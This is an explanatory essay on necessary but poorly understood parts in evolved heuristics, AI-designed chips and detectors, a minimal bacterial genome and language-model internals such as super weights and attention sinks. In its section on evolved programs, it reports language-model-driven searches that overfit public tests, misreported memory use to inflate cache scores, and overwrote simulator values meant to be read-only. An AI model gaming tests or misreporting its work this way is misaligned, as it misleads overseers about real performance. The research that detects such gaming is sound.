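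Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that "FunSearch outputs programs that tend to be interpretable". Their claim has some merit for c12. They noticed that several of their rules use a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and Herrmann and Pallez confirmed this. The two groups disagree partly about what "interpretable" means. Herrmann and Pallez think a person should be able not only to read a program but also to predict from it what the method will do, and nobody who looked at c14 would have predicted that it would beat BestFit.

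They go further and say that they would have had to analyze c14 the same way if the program had been completely hidden. That seems a little too strong, because the formula led them to compare c14 with WorstFit. With a hidden program, they would have had to guess which comparison to make.

Explanations written by the language model can also mislead. A later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), evolves descriptions in ordinary language alongside the code. One line of its best packing rule adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the bin has more than four times as much space as the item needs, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The comment beside the line describes it as a term "to penalize large bins", but the rule chooses the bin with the highest score, so the line favours them.

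Some evolved programs are easier to understand. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) evolved functions that estimate how far a planning program is from its goal. On 720 tasks from problem types the search had not used, the best evolved function solved 368, while the best of 19 human-designed functions solved 352. The evolved function is a variant of a well-known 2001 method, with added penalties for steps that interfere with each other and for goals not yet reached. Gestrin and Seipp consider it and one other program interpretable.

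They call a third program "difficult to parse". It adds and multiplies distances, levels and weights, with several unexplained constants. In their outline, one of the added terms is the same for every state of a given task. If the outline is accurate, that term can't affect the search, because the search only compares states with each other.

### Parts that help only on the benchmark

A part can be necessary for a high score but useless for the job the score was meant to measure. The strange line in c14 helps with the items it evolved on, but the complete rule does badly almost everywhere else. Sim and colleagues tested c12, c14 and three other evolved packing rules on 6,064 problems from twelve collections. BestFit did best overall and c12 came second. c14 was the worst of the ten rules on every collection, often by a wide margin, and it matched or beat all the others on just one problem.

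Pelleriti and colleagues saw a similar gap in programming contests, where competitors can use public tests but private tests decide the result. On at least 30 per cent of the problems they checked, two of the four systems produced programs that were overfitted to the public tests. In one contest, ShinkaEvolve's program gained on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The chosen designs improved on the starting program less in the final tests than their results during the search had suggested.

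Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, looked systematically for such failures in 30 evolved programs, which came from three search systems and two language models applied to five computing tasks. Their software searched for valid inputs on which an evolved program did worse than the human-written program it had started from, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. The evolved program was much slower in 25 cases, used much more memory in 11, crashed or gave an invalid result in 7, and gave a worse answer in 6.

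One task was to distribute language models across a set of GPUs, the chips that run them, without overloading any one chip. The 45-line human-written program takes the models in order of demand and puts each on the chip under the least pressure. OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, turned this into a 66-line program, and a system called Engram turned it into a 456-line program. Both evolved programs scored higher on the benchmark.

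The 66-line program multiplies each model's demand by its size to decide which model to place first. It also penalises a chip that would end up under more pressure than all the others. Neither step follows from the task, but both suit the benchmark's mix of models. If many small models are in heavy demand, the program places them too late and can do worse than the original 45-line program. It is also slower, because it checks all the other chips for each chip it considers. Doubling the number of chips roughly quadruples its running time but only doubles the original's.

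The 456-line program tries many orders and placement rules, then repeatedly moves and swaps models. It accepts a swap only if it immediately improves the result, so the program can get stuck with an arrangement that must get worse before it can improve.

Zhou and colleagues identified these steps by reading the code and confirmed that the complete programs did worse on other inputs. They don't report deleting the steps one at a time, so it isn't certain how much each contributes to the higher score or to the failures. The 49 weaknesses are real, but because the software searched for the worst inputs, their number doesn't indicate how often a user would run into one.

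One of the crashes is easier to trace to a particular part. The program decides how many copies of each component of a large model to make. The original version adds one copy at a time, always for the component with the most work per copy. The evolved version saves time by choosing up to 20 components at once. If there are only 8 components and 288 copies to assign, it tries to read a ninth item from a list of eight and crashes.

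Zhou and colleagues then added their checks to the search, so that any candidate with a detected weakness lost 100 points. For placing models on chips, the gain over the human program fell from 19 per cent to nothing. For scheduling database transactions, it fell from 49 per cent to 3.9 per cent. This suggests most of the earlier gain depended on the parts that caused the weaknesses. But for copying components, the score rose from 0.141 to 0.153, against 0.126 for the human program, so removing weaknesses doesn't always lower performance. Merely telling the language model to avoid weaknesses didn't work.

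### The cache that gave the wrong size

The clearest case of a part that served only the benchmark comes from work on caches, which keep recently used data quickly accessible. When a cache is full, a rule decides what to remove. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 evolve such rules in a simulator for fifty rounds. Each rule stores some data about every cached object and has to report how much memory that data uses. The evolved rules reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The main text attributes this error to several rules, including the best one, while the appendix attributes it to all fifty.

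The simulator uses this figure to work out how many objects fit. Take a cache of one million bytes and objects of 100 bytes each. With 40 bytes of notes per object, it has room for 7,142 objects, but if the simulator counts only 16 bytes, it allows 8,620. A cache with more objects in it more often has the one that is needed, so the rule scores better. (The larger the objects, the smaller the advantage.)

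In an ablation test, the false figure would appear to be a necessary part, because correcting it lowers the score. How it raises the score in the simulator is clear. In a real computer, however, the extra objects would take up memory that the cache wasn't supposed to use. When Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the figure by hand, the best rule was still better than a simple one that throws out the oldest object first, so the false figure was responsible for only part of the gain.

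They tried again with Claude Code, a more capable setup that let the model inspect the simulator's code and run its own tests. The ten resulting rules reported their memory use correctly. But several, including the best, overwrote one of the simulator's internal values, which rules are only supposed to read. The second-best rule had a memory error in the code for deleting a particular object. The tests never deleted objects that way, so the error didn't affect its score.

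Their remedy, Vulcan, uses bookkeeping code written by people and has the language model write only the function that ranks the objects, so an evolved rule can't get a memory figure wrong. They had first tried a much tighter restriction, in which the model could only choose among eight objects picked by a standard rule. This also prevented the violations, but the evolved rule was hardly better than the standard one.

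### When a search does its own ablations

Some automated systems now remove parts themselves and use the result to decide what to keep. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCast*, built one that designs neural networks for forecasting quantities such as air pollution or electricity use. EvoCast first finds the best of its existing networks for the task. Language models then propose which mechanisms to remove and write the altered code, and a fixed program trains and scores each version. For a mechanism *a*, the effect of removal is

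Δ(*a*) = error without *a* − error of the complete network

EvoCast turns the result into a label and an instruction for the language model that plans the next changes:

| Result of removal | Label | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Error clearly rises | Essential | Preserve the core function and modify cautiously |
| Error clearly falls | Harmful or redundant | Replace or restructure first |
| Little change | Weak or uncertain | Keep as something to explore |

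EvoCast can thus protect a mechanism without anyone knowing what it contributes. The planner is told to preserve the "core function", which requires knowing what that function is, but Δ measures only how much the error rises. The filter in the imaginary radio would be labeled "essential", and a planner that followed the instruction might never try removing it together with the motor.

The label could also go out of date. Xu and colleagues describe the ablations as a stage before up to twenty rounds of redesign, in which each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. These changes may make an essential mechanism dispensable, or make the design depend on one that seemed weak. Repeating the ablations after each accepted change would detect many such shifts but would require more training runs.

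EvoCast does have sensible safeguards. It treats a crash as a programming failure, not as evidence about the mechanism, and it accepts a new network only if the improvement recurs when training starts from different random numbers. On three forecasting tasks, the final networks had 2 to 12 per cent less squared error than the starting networks.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of EvoCast itself. On one task, forecasting the number of pedestrians in Melbourne, the final squared error rose from 0.1626 to 0.1735 without the stage that tests mechanisms by removing them. It was also 0.1735 when they instead removed the stage that summarises the data. Both stages seem to help, though Xu and colleagues don't report removing them together.

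## Do computer-designed devices and genomes contain such parts?

Some computer-designed devices and genomes do contain working parts that nobody can explain. The clearest case is a bacterium with a stripped-down genome, which can't grow properly without dozens of genes whose function is unknown. Computer-designed plans for gravitational-wave detectors probably contain such parts too. The wireless chips that became famous in 2025 because "humans cannot really understand them" are a weaker case, since reports on them don't describe anyone removing a feature to see what changed.

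### Chips with random-looking shapes

The chips handle millimetre waves, the very high radio frequencies that some 5G modems use. At these frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal determines which signals it passes, reflects or splits. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers typically start with a chosen arrangement of functional units and then adjust it, so each unit has a role before optimisation begins.

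Inverse design starts from the desired behaviour and leaves the shape to a computer. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, use one version to design the metal network that combines the outputs inside an amplifier:

1. Divide the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty.
2. Train a neural network to predict how any pattern of squares will treat signals, so that it can stand in for a slow physical simulation.
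3. Let a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, look for a pattern whose predicted behaviour comes close to the target.

A 17-by-17 grid allows 2²⁸⁹ patterns, or about 10⁸⁷, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, working with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also uses deep learning to predict what a metal structure will do. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Nature Communications, 2024) describes the group's method, which produces designs in minutes. It can design filters, antennas and power splitters, according to *Does This Count as Alien Technology?*. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the chips the team manufactured outperformed existing designs. But many of the algorithm's other designs didn't work, and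 Sengupta said human designers still have to correct such failures.

Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that Sengupta had just described the structures as complex and random-looking when he made his famous remark, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He was referring to their shapes. An engineer can't look at the pattern and point to the patch that does the filtering, so the roles of its features are unclear. But the laws of electromagnetism that govern the chips are well established, and a simulator can calculate how a signal moves through any pattern of metal. Live Science adds that conventional chips of this kind are often too complex for a person to understand fully.

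A shape can be hard to understand without any particular part of it being necessary. Neither the paper's abstract nor the press reports mention a test in which someone filled in one gap, or removed one patch of metal, and measured the loss. Such a test would take little computation to start. On a 17 by 17 grid, it would take 289 predictions to flip each square once and 41,616 to flip every pair, though a full simulation would have to confirm the interesting results. Many squares might turn out not to matter. Or nearly all of them might matter a little because the signal spreads across the whole pattern, in which case individual squares might not have separate functions.

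Newer designs may be even harder to understand. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that the Princeton work used a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, now uses search algorithms that need no neural network or training data to design chips with several layers. These chips are smaller and perform better, but someone testing them would have many more pieces to remove.

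### Experiments that looked wrong

Optics experiments are easier to interpret because they consist of separate lasers, mirrors and crystals whose individual behavior physicists already know. Physicists may still be puzzled about why a component is in an unusual place.

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn began using a program, MELVIN, that assembled virtual experiments from ordinary laboratory components to produce complex forms of entanglement. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so that measurements on them match. Using two crystals and enough resources for two pairs of photons, MELVIN found an experiment with ten joint states, one more than Krenn had thought possible. The photons in each pair could match in three ways, much as if both were red, both green or both blue, so he had assumed that two pairs could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states.

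Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that finding the explanation took a few days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, then his doctoral adviser. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair. In MELVIN's layout, either one crystal produces all the photons or the other does, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two possibilities. The photons' paths overlap so that the photons seem to have passed through both crystals. Their crystal of origin then becomes an additional property that can be entangled. Leonard Mandel had used this technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about it, and nobody had connected it with entanglement of this kind.

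Once the group understood what the overlapping paths contributed, it could use them in other experiments that people designed by hand, which is good evidence that the explanation was right. The explanation also led to an unexpected link with graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. When the group counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources, it got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, which matched a known sequence in graph theory. Krenn's group now writes quantum experiments as graphs. Scientific American reports that MELVIN's designs took days or even weeks to understand, while those of a later program, THESEUS, made sense almost immediately.

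An unfamiliar design may contain no unexplained parts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a search for a better way to entangle two particles that have never met. Krenn's student Soren Arlt got a layout so unlike the standard one that Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong". It was simpler than the standard layout and used ideas from multiphoton interference, another area of optics. The group checked it mathematically, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University confirmed it by building the experiment.

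### The detector that took months to understand

Krenn also worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari of the LIGO Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). LIGO detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions, by using laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes Urania, a program that designs such detectors in simulation. Physical Review X published the work in 2025.

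Urania starts with a grid of beam splitters, which are partial mirrors that divide a beam of light. Ordinary mirrors surround each one, and lasers can be placed at the edges of the grid. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. Some of these set how much light each partial mirror lets through, and a mirror that lets nearly all of it through has almost no effect. The program can therefore change the layout gradually by adjusting numbers, rather than by adding or removing whole components.

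The score measured sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, Urania found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. Like the false memory figure in the evolved cache rules, the features that produced those peaks improved only the test score.

Unlike the chip designers, Krenn and colleagues removed parts. They set each optical element to let through as much light as possible, or as little, and kept the new setting if sensitivity hardly changed. This is essentially Thompson's clamping search applied to mirrors instead of logic cells, and it typically removed most of the lasers. They also tested the spaces between elements. Later they simplified the best designs by hand, for example by replacing several mirrors with one that had the same effect.

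Urania found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for the same task. (The preprint's breakdown by purpose adds up to 59, a number that also appears in one of its captions.) Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail, and several of the explanations rest on simulated removals or replacements:

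- Most of the designs they studied send a separate laser into each arm, whereas LIGO splits one beam between the two. When they put Voyager's arrangement into one of the new designs, it responded to gravitational waves in the same way. The odd arrangement does the familiar job, but with weaker lasers: two of 36 watts instead of one of 152.
- In the all-purpose design, a little light leaks from a three-kilometre filter back into the main instrument. Sealing the leak shows what it contributes. With the leak, the design is 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz.
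- The design for detecting exploding stars includes mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, which light can push around easily. To see what this pushing does, the researchers made every mirror in the simulation infinitely heavy. They found that the pressure of the light normally amplifies the signal about a thousandfold, while the noise grows only slightly.

The three-kilometre filter seems to have puzzled the researchers more than any other component. According to Quanta Magazine, it is a ring between the main instrument and the detector, and the team needed months to understand the design. Adhikari said that students who proposed it would have been told it was ridiculous. The light in a detector fluctuates slightly in strength, which jostles the mirrors and hides weak signals. The filter treats different frequencies differently, so that the jostling's effect largely cancels out before the measurement.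 Physicists had proposed the principle decades earlier, but according to Quanta Magazine nobody had tried it in an experiment. Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had known about the design.

Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's group, explains the all-purpose design differently, attributing the detector's wider range to an arrangement that offsets the way the arms delay different frequencies. The paper's explanation is better supported, because it calculates how strongly the fluctuations reach the measurement and finds that the design suppresses them at all frequencies. Still, it is a little worrying that the group has published two different explanations of the design it understands best.

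Krenn and colleagues call the third design, for studying neutron stars after they merge, the least intuitive of the three. To get a version simple enough to explain, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original. The features they removed were therefore necessary, at least in combination, for the original performance. They explain the simpler detector well, but they don't say what the removed features contributed.

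The other designs are in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, writes that many of their tricks remain baffling. The program had already removed elements that made little difference, so the designs probably contain many elements that matter but whose role nobody has worked out. How these elements produce their effects is less mysterious than in Thompson's chip, because the simulator contains only known physics and can trace the light through every mirror.

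But those elements have been shown to be necessary only in simulation, because nobody has built any of these detectors. The simplified versions at first had far too much thermal noise, a disturbance caused by heat in the mirrors, so the researchers had to optimise them again after raising the minimum path length between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres. According to the group's web page, the program still leaves out several other disturbances, including ground vibrations, and adding them might change which designs are best. Mirrors that seem essential now might then be unnecessary.

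### A cell with genes nobody can explain

JCVI-syn3.0 is a bacterium with the smallest genome of any organism that can grow by itself in a laboratory broth. Its designers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, led by Clyde Hutchison, announced it in 2016. They chose which genes to keep, but the genes had evolved naturally.

The project began with a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. This copy had 901 genes. As *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* recounts, researchers first used existing knowledge to work out on paper which genes a cell should need. The resulting genome didn't produce a living cell. They then turned to ablation. They used a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself at random places, to disrupt genes throughout the genome, and looked at which disruptions the cells could tolerate. After four rounds,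 they had sorted the genes into five groups:

| Effect of disrupting the gene | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| No surviving cells with the gene disrupted | 240 |
| Severe harm to growth | 48 |
| Some harm to growth | 126 |
| Very little harm to growth | 55 |
| Frequently disrupted without apparent harm | 432 |

Biologists call the 240 genes essential. A gene is quasi-essential if the cell can live without it but grows more slowly.

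According to *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism*, a genome without any of the "non-essential" genes didn't support life. Some of those genes can replace each other, so the cell needs at least one of them. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, add that the genome's designers kept a few apparently unnecessary genes because this made the genome easier to build.

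The finished genome has 473 genes, of which 438 code for proteins and 35 for RNA molecules. Biologists could not name a specific function for 149 of the genes, almost a third. They had a general idea of what 84 of these did, such as the type of chemical reaction that a protein helps along, but no idea what the other 65 or so did.

Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggested approaching the problem as an engineer would, by asking what jobs a cell must do and then looking for genes that could do them. Some of those jobs are easy to overlook, such as disposing of damaged proteins or poisonous by-products. Their work helped reduce the number of complete unknowns. The latest count is by Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (August 2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They began with 56 proteins that still had no useful description,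 compared their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins, and found informative similarities for 16, leaving 40 without a useful description.

The figure of 40 should be compared with the earlier figure of about 65, not with 149, which includes genes that biologists partly understood from the start. Biologists have also made progress on those partly understood genes, but Mushegian and colleagues don't give a new total for them.

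The 16 newly described proteins aren't fully explained either. Similarity to a known protein suggests a function, but experiments still have to confirm it. Gene 0325, for example, probably codes for a transporter, a protein that carries substances through the cell's outer membrane. The cell can process certain sugars but has no known way to bring them in, so Mushegian and colleagues suggest that this may be the missing transporter. An earlier computer prediction was that it carries niacin, a vitamin.

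At least five of the 16 resemble enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but seem to have lost that ability. Gene 0281 is related to a bacterial toxin, but all four of the building blocks that the toxin needs to work have changed. The cell still can't live without the gene. Biologists now have a good idea of where the gene came from, but it can't be doing the same job as its ancestor.

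Gene 0731 resembles genes for toxins that can stop a cell from dividing, and its neighbour, gene 0730, resembles genes for the antidote. Removing only the antidote gene seriously harms the original bacterium, probably because it leaves the toxin unchecked. The designers left the toxin gene out of JCVI-syn3.0, so the antidote gene should have become unnecessary. But in a later test on a close relative of that cell, disrupting the antidote gene still slowed growth, so the protein it encodes may have another function.

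Or perhaps the cell doesn't need the protein at all. A transposon can affect genes next to the one it lands in, so the gene it hit may seem necessary because of damage to a neighbour. Cells survived only if the transposon was inserted in one direction at sites inside two of the 16 genes and close to two others, one of which was the antidote gene. Damage to a neighbour can't explain gene 0281, however, which Mushegian and colleagues conclude must make something the cell needs.

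Three of the 16 genes weren't needed in JCVI-syn3A, a healthier version of the cell, which still grew when researchers disrupted them. The original labels could still be right, because one of JCVI-syn3A's 19 extra genes might do the same job as a gene that JCVI-syn3.0 needed. The list also depends on the broth, which supplies many things that a cell in the wild would have to make itself.

The hardest case may be gene 0835, which is essential. It makes a protein that the cell probably exports, and half of that protein folds into a shape like a cupped palm. Mushegian and colleagues searched public databases and found no protein with a similar sequence or structure. *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* (Danchin 2021) points out that unrelated proteins can do the same job in different organisms. Gene 0835 may therefore still do something ordinary in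 an unfamiliar way.

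## Do trained neural networks contain such parts?

Trained neural networks contain such parts, some as small as a single parameter. Setting one parameter out of about seven billion to zero can leave a language model unable to write a sensible sentence. Researchers now understand much of how that parameter acts, and some recent models work without the huge internal values it produces. Other things remain unexplained, including the residue left whenever researchers try to break a model's activity into meaningful pieces.

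A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block receives a normalised copy of the vector, rescaled to a standard length, and adds its result to the original. The original vector is the running total described earlier, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more, and an output layer converts it into a score for each possible next token. Weights are another name for a model's parameters, and activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text.

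### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, which is close to guessing. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on text from Wikipedia. When the researchers kept that weight and instead zeroed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger than it, average accuracy was still 69.2 per cent.

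They called the first number a super weight and found between one and six of them in each of nine models. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without its super weight, the most probable next word is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

One super weight matters more than thousands of larger weights partly because of its position. It is in the last step of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer, where it multiplies an activation that is already large. The product is a huge activation that passes unchanged through most of the remaining layers. Setting the weight to zero shrinks that activation by 75 per cent.

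To measure how much of the damage comes from losing the huge activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the activation. They report that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the repaired model's score matches the intact model's to the second decimal place, although its perplexity on Wikipedia was still above 700, so those two entries look like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31 per cent. By either figure, more than half of the damage must have another cause, perhaps the weight's smaller effects on other tokens.

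Yu and colleagues have weaker evidence for the super weight's role than for the route by which it acts. They observed that removing the weight doubles the probability of "the" and multiplies that of a comma by ten, and concluded that super weights suppress such common tokens. This inference has the same flaw as concluding that a radio part suppresses howling because the radio howls without it, as in Gregory's example. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that models fall back on the general frequency of words when they are very uncertain. A badly damaged model might therefore produce "the" and commas whatever the missing part used to do.

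Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead and saw no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal, but those five models may still have super weights. Yu and colleagues had already found that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight, which is why they look for spikes in the activations.

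Weights that a model needs can still be a poor choice for training. When Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve OLMo-1B by training only its 4,096 largest weights, its accuracy on science questions fell from 61 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same blocks raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

A super weight can also be replaceable. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting the super weight in OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance through a different pattern of changes spread over many weights, rather than by restoring the old value. No other part of the network had compensated for the deletion without training, as later layers often do after an ablation, but the network could evidently work without the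 original value once other weights had changed.

Similar bottlenecks exist at a slightly larger scale. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin et al. (2026) destroyed a model's command of language by disabling three to ten neurons, and linked the result to super weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a handful of crucial units in models that send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks.

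### Huge activations that hardly vary

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the huge activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, several months before the super weight was named. In LLaMA2-7B, a successor of Llama-7B, they found at most four huge activations among the roughly 40,000 that a short sentence produces at one layer. The largest was above 2,000, while a typical activation was about 0.2. The huge activations always occurred at the same two positions in the vector, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

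As the earlier discussion of ablation methods mentioned, it makes an enormous difference what one puts in their place:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

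(The perplexity figures are for text from Wikipedia.) Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm.

The model needs these values even though they carry almost no information. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages about 2,557 and typically varies by only 141, whatever the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that it acts as a bias, a constant that the model adds to its calculations. Setting a constant to zero removes it, but replacing it with its average changes nothing. A researcher who only replaced values with their averages, usually the safer method, would therefore have classed some of the most important numbers in the model as unnecessary.

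Where the constant comes from is now fairly clear. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced it in LLaMA2-7B:

1. The first token has nothing before it, so attention heads can copy information only from the token itself. Every later token receives a mixture from several tokens, and mixing evens out the extremes. The first token's vector therefore stays unusually variable.
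2. In the second layer, neuron 7890 of the feed-forward block responds strongly to such a vector and hardly at all to the others.
3. That neuron has an exceptionally large weight leading to position 2533, where the massive activation appears.

The weight that connects neuron 7890 to position 2533 is the super weight that Yu and colleagues had listed for this model two years earlier. So this weight and the massive activation are two stages of one mechanism.

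Li and colleagues tested the first step by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens. That token then attracted attention as the first token normally does. This is stronger evidence than an ablation would have been, because they produced the effect in a new place by supplying its supposed cause.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the value is either huge or absent. (The two Suns are different people.) For an affected position in the vector, the feed-forward block's output is approximately

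*λ*(*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the token's normalised vector, *s* is a fixed direction, *λ* is a very large constant, and the dot product *s* · *h* measures how far the vector points in that direction. Because of the square, a token that lines up with *s* ten times as well as another gets an output a hundred times as large. In seven models, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in a text, so the meaning of the first token hardly matters. One or a few blocks near the end of the model add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations before the output.

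*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger down further, to a single entry in the block's input. In each model they studied, this entry controls whether the massive activations appear.

In the middle layers, the constant acts through normalisation. If a vector has 4,096 entries, each about 0.5 in size, normalising it to a standard length of 64 scales each entry to about 1. If one entry is 2,500 instead, it accounts for almost all of the length, and the others shrink to about 0.013. The next block then receives almost the same vector whatever the token was, and attention heads learn to detect that vector.

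Massive activations also cause practical problems. Engineers compress models by storing their numbers less precisely, which is hard when a few values are thousands of times larger than the rest. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), massive activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and produced infinities.

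### Why models attend to a token that means little

For each token, an attention head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in proportion to their shares. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a standard model trained for the study, the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention on average, and 83 per cent in one layer. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its large share is odd because the first token usually has nothing to do with the word the model is predicting.

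Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that limiting the values that cause the sinks in a trained model often makes its output almost random.

The most widely held explanation is that the sink lets a head reduce its output when it has nothing useful to copy. The shares of attention must add up to 1, so a head that picks out, say, the subject of a verb must still put its attention somewhere when there is no verb. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token contributes an unusually small vector when a head copies from it. Suppose the other tokens would contribute a vector of length 10 if they received all the attention. If the head gives 95 per cent of its attention to the first token, the others contribute a vector of length only 0.5, and the first token adds almost nothing.

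*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for one artificial task. The model has to output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. Any standard single-layer model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on one fixed token wherever there is no trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A model whose attention shares don't have to add up to 1 learned the same task without a sink, which supports the explanation.

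Researchers have proposed two reasons why a head would need turning down. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that repeated copying across layers would otherwise mix the tokens' vectors too much. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that heads with sinks mostly deal with nearby tokens, and suggest that a sink lets them ignore distant text. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, sinks became much rarer. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the volume-control explanation.

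In models that handle images, sinks may do more than turn other things down. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on such models, cites recent work arguing that their sinks carry information about the picture as a whole.

The origin of sinks is less settled. In a finished model, the massive activation comes first and leads to the sink, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how the sink may produce the massive activation during training. Training adjusts a model by sending corrections backwards from its mistakes. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their corrections accumulate there, which seems to drive the activation upwards. Researchers who weakened the flow of corrections along this path got a model with sinks but without massive activations. Anyone who inferred the history from the finished model alone would probably get this order wrong.

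### Models without sinks

If a sink acts as a volume control, a model with a dedicated volume control shouldn't need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a gate that multiplies each attention head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the models also performed better. A version that added only 1.6 million weights to a model of 15 billion lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that gating weakens the backward flow of corrections to the first token.

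Sun, Canziani and colleagues then compared many designs by training models with seven billion weights from scratch. The table shows some of their results. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that acts on each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
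| Gate that depends on the current text | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions with long preceding text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

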